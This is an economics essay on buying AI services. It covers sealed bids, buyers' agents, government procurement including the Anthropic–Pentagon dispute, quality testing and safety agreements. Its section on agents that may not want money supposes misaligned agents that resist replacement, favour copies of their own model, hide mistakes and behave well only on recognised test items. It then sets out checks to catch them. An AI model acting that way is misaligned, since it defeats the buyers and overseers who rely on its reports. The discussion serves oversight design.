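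Hiding bidders' identities from graders is fairly easy, although an AI grader might recognize the style of its own developer's model. Hiding the winner from other bidders is harder when a contract is large. Sealed bids accomplish little if every provider bids its public list price. They work better for customized contracts, where a provider can offer a discount that its rivals don't see.

Sealed bids are probably best suited to buying hosting for a downloadable model. Several companies can offer to run Kimi K3.1 Pro for a year, so the buyer can compare prices for what is supposed to be the same product. The winner might save money by quietly running a smaller or compressed version, so the buyer would need to repeat a set of test tasks after signing the contract.

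### Buyers' agents that hold back

AI agents could also do the buying. Mukherjee and Chang (2025) suggest in *Agentic AI* that such agents could disrupt collusion by not rushing to the cheapest seller. In their example, two airlines keep fares high because each expects a cut to start a price war. If one cuts its fare, travelers' agents move only some of their bookings to it. The rival loses little, so it may not think a price war is worthwhile.

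Mukherjee and Chang accept that holding back also reduces the reward for cutting the fare, but they expect collusion to weaken over time. Their proposal is a thought experiment, without a formal model or a simulation. It can be checked using the basic condition.

Suppose 30 percent of each airline's customers always move to a cheaper rival and the rest never do. An airline that undercuts slightly gains 30 percent more passengers. In a price war, it can always return to the high fare and keep 70 percent of its usual passengers, so it loses at most 30 percent of its profit per period. Limited switching reduces the gain from undercutting and the loss from a price war equally, so the threshold for collusion stays at 0.5, or 1 − 1/N with N airlines. Travelers are worse off because competing airlines can now charge more.

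If the agents instead hold back only until the rival reacts, the formula for secret price cuts, δ/(1 − δ) ≥ x/q, applies. As before, x is the cheater's extra profit as a share of its normal profit, and q is the chance each period that the rival notices.

| How travelers' agents respond to a price cut | x | q | Threshold for collusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All move at once, and the rival notices | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
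| A tenth move, but the rival sees the new fare | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| A tenth move, and the rival rarely notices | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

Holding back helps only if it hides the price cut more than it shrinks the reward for making it. Airline fares and AI providers' list prices are public, so in those markets the proposal would probably make collusion easier. It is more promising where buyers get private quotes and sellers learn about rivals' price cuts mainly from lost orders.

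Resisting the airlines also requires some travelers to pass up cheap seats. Each traveler would rather have an agent that takes the discount and leave the resisting to other people's agents. A company whose agent served millions of travelers could solve this problem by deciding for all of them, but it would then be choosing which of its own customers pay more.

A more promising strategy is the opposite: buyers' agents quickly move a lot of business to the seller that cuts its price and stay with it during the price war. Johnson and colleagues tested a similar marketplace rule, which protected a price-cutter from being undercut in turn. The agents would need to coordinate on which seller to reward, and the law on buyer cartels may limit how competing businesses can do that.

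An individual buyer can also use an agent to make its refusals more believable. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares this to Thomas Schelling's point that people can gain an advantage by sending a negotiator whose incentives differ from their own. A manager who needs a job done today may give in and pay $12. But if the manager has given the agent a $10 limit that nobody can change until next week, a seller that knows this has no reason to hold out for more.

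### Government as the large buyer

The US government is one of the few customers large enough to affect how AI companies behave. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, with measures such as data portability and clear pricing (memorandum M-25-22).

The General Services Administration also negotiates prices for all federal agencies. In August 2025 it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their chatbots for $1 per agency for a year. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents, and Musk's xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. These prices would bring in almost no revenue, so the companies presumably expected agencies to become regular customers, as in Klemperer's model of early discounts. The renewal prices will be better evidence of the government's bargaining power than the introductory ones.

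The largest public dispute has been over terms. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026, after months of failed negotiations, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

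In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked those two orders and struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling still let the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms and choose another provider (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that overly restricted AI could fail during important operations (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

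An ordinary buyer can withdraw only its own orders, but the government tried to withdraw other buyers' orders too by barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic. This gave it far more power over one seller, but there is little reason to expect the ban to lower prices. If four equal providers serve a government and it excludes one, the threshold for collusion among the rest falls from 0.75 to 0.67, making collusion easier. The government may have had good military reasons for its decision, but a buyer that wants competition should weigh such reasons against the loss of a supplier.

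The dispute also shows why identical terms are weak evidence of collusion. Several companies might refuse to supply autonomous weapons because each thinks its own models are too unreliable. It would be more suspicious if a company privately wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms and refused only because its rivals had promised to refuse too.

### Quality, dependence and whose agent it is

Companies that can't openly raise prices could let quality slip instead, and customers might not notice. Woolf says new models are hard to tell apart except by subjective impressions. But he also describes GPT-6 Sol as a disappointment that OpenAI replaced within a week, so customers can notice a large drop in quality quickly.

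Small changes take more testing to detect. Suppose a model normally gets 90 percent of a company's tasks right. If it gets 85 out of 100 test tasks right, chance could explain the result, because an unchanged model would do that badly about 7 percent of the time. If it gets 850 out of 1,000 right, the company can be almost certain that something has changed. It isn't practical for a small business to check 1,000 answers, but a purchasing group could do it once for all its members. The group would have to keep the tasks secret and mix them with ordinary work so that a provider couldn't treat them differently.

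Dependence on AI could also grow. Changing models is easy when a programmer only has to change a setting, and engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Kharazian could classify by department. But the share from customer service and support rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. An agent that handles refunds and has access to customers' records is probably harder to replace. Buyers can prepare for a switch most easily before the agent goes into service, by keeping its instructions, records and test tasks outside the provider's system.

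The agent that chooses between providers may come from one of them. Mukherjee and Chang suggest separating the systems that serve buyers from those that serve sellers, with barriers like those financial firms use to prevent conflicts of interest. They warn that this could lose economies of scale. Without such a rule, a buyer can still compare offers by running a downloadable model on its own computers. That removes the seller's day-to-day control over the model, although its training could still have biased it.

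### Agents that may not want money

A dishonest purchasing officer wants money or a job, so an employer can estimate roughly how much it must pay to keep the officer honest. A misaligned AI agent, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend, might be indifferent to payment and pursue goals such as avoiding replacement or helping other copies of the same model. A reward for reporting another agent's mistakes would then have no effect.

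The basic condition still applies if π stands for whatever the agents value, but the buyer can't calculate π without knowing what that is. The buyer does control some things an agent would need for almost any goal, such as more tasks, access to other systems and permission to keep running, and could withdraw them from an agent that covers up mistakes. But an agent that expects to lose them has a stronger reason to hide what it did, just as heavier fines can make a cartel more careful.

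A buyer can limit what agents do together without knowing their goals. It can stop the agent that writes a report from exchanging messages with the agent that checks it, remove the writer's name, and put deliberate mistakes into some reports. If the checker normally catches 95 percent of these mistakes but only 60 percent when its own developer's model appears to be the writer, the buyer has evidence that the checker favors that model, even without knowing why. A capable agent might recognize the planted mistakes and behave well only on those. Competition between providers doesn't prevent this, but it lets the buyer replace a model that fails the tests.

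### Could competition undermine agreements on safety?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Like members of a cartel, companies that agree to delay powerful models have to define what counts as a delay, notice cheating and be able to punish it. Buyers can therefore damage a safety agreement with the same measures that break up price-fixing. For example, a government that offers a huge contract to whoever has the best model in June rewards a company for skipping safety tests to be ready in time.

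Courts have long been suspicious of safety as an excuse for limiting competition. American engineers once banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). AI companies have a stronger case, since the race between them could create the danger. But a delay reduces supply while demand is growing, so it could raise prices even if everyone's motives were good.

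The conflict is smaller if governments set the limits. Amodei proposed legislation in November, and companies that obey a law don't need a private agreement with their rivals. Large companies could still lobby for rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Laws also take a long time to pass, and they bind only the companies within their jurisdiction.

Buyers can help by requiring bidders to meet safety standards and letting them compete on price. A tender could accept only models that have passed an independent test and completed a set waiting period. Even a large contract would then give companies no reason to skip these steps.

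An agreement to delay and an agreement on prices also need different information. To enforce a delay, companies have to know about each other's training runs and test results, but not what customers paid. A government could publish the safety results and give private prices only to auditors, which would make a delay easier to police without doing the same for a price agreement. Meetings about safety would still give executives a chance to discuss prices, so an independent body should run them and keep a record.

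Downloadable models are harder to reconcile with a slowdown. If the leading closed developers paused for three months while Moonshot kept its present pace, Moonshot's lag would almost disappear. Customers would have a better alternative to the closed providers, which would give those providers a strong reason to end the pause. The effect would be smaller if downloadable models improve partly by copying closed ones. If they don't, a pause longer than about three months would have to include the developers that buyers rely on to keep prices down.
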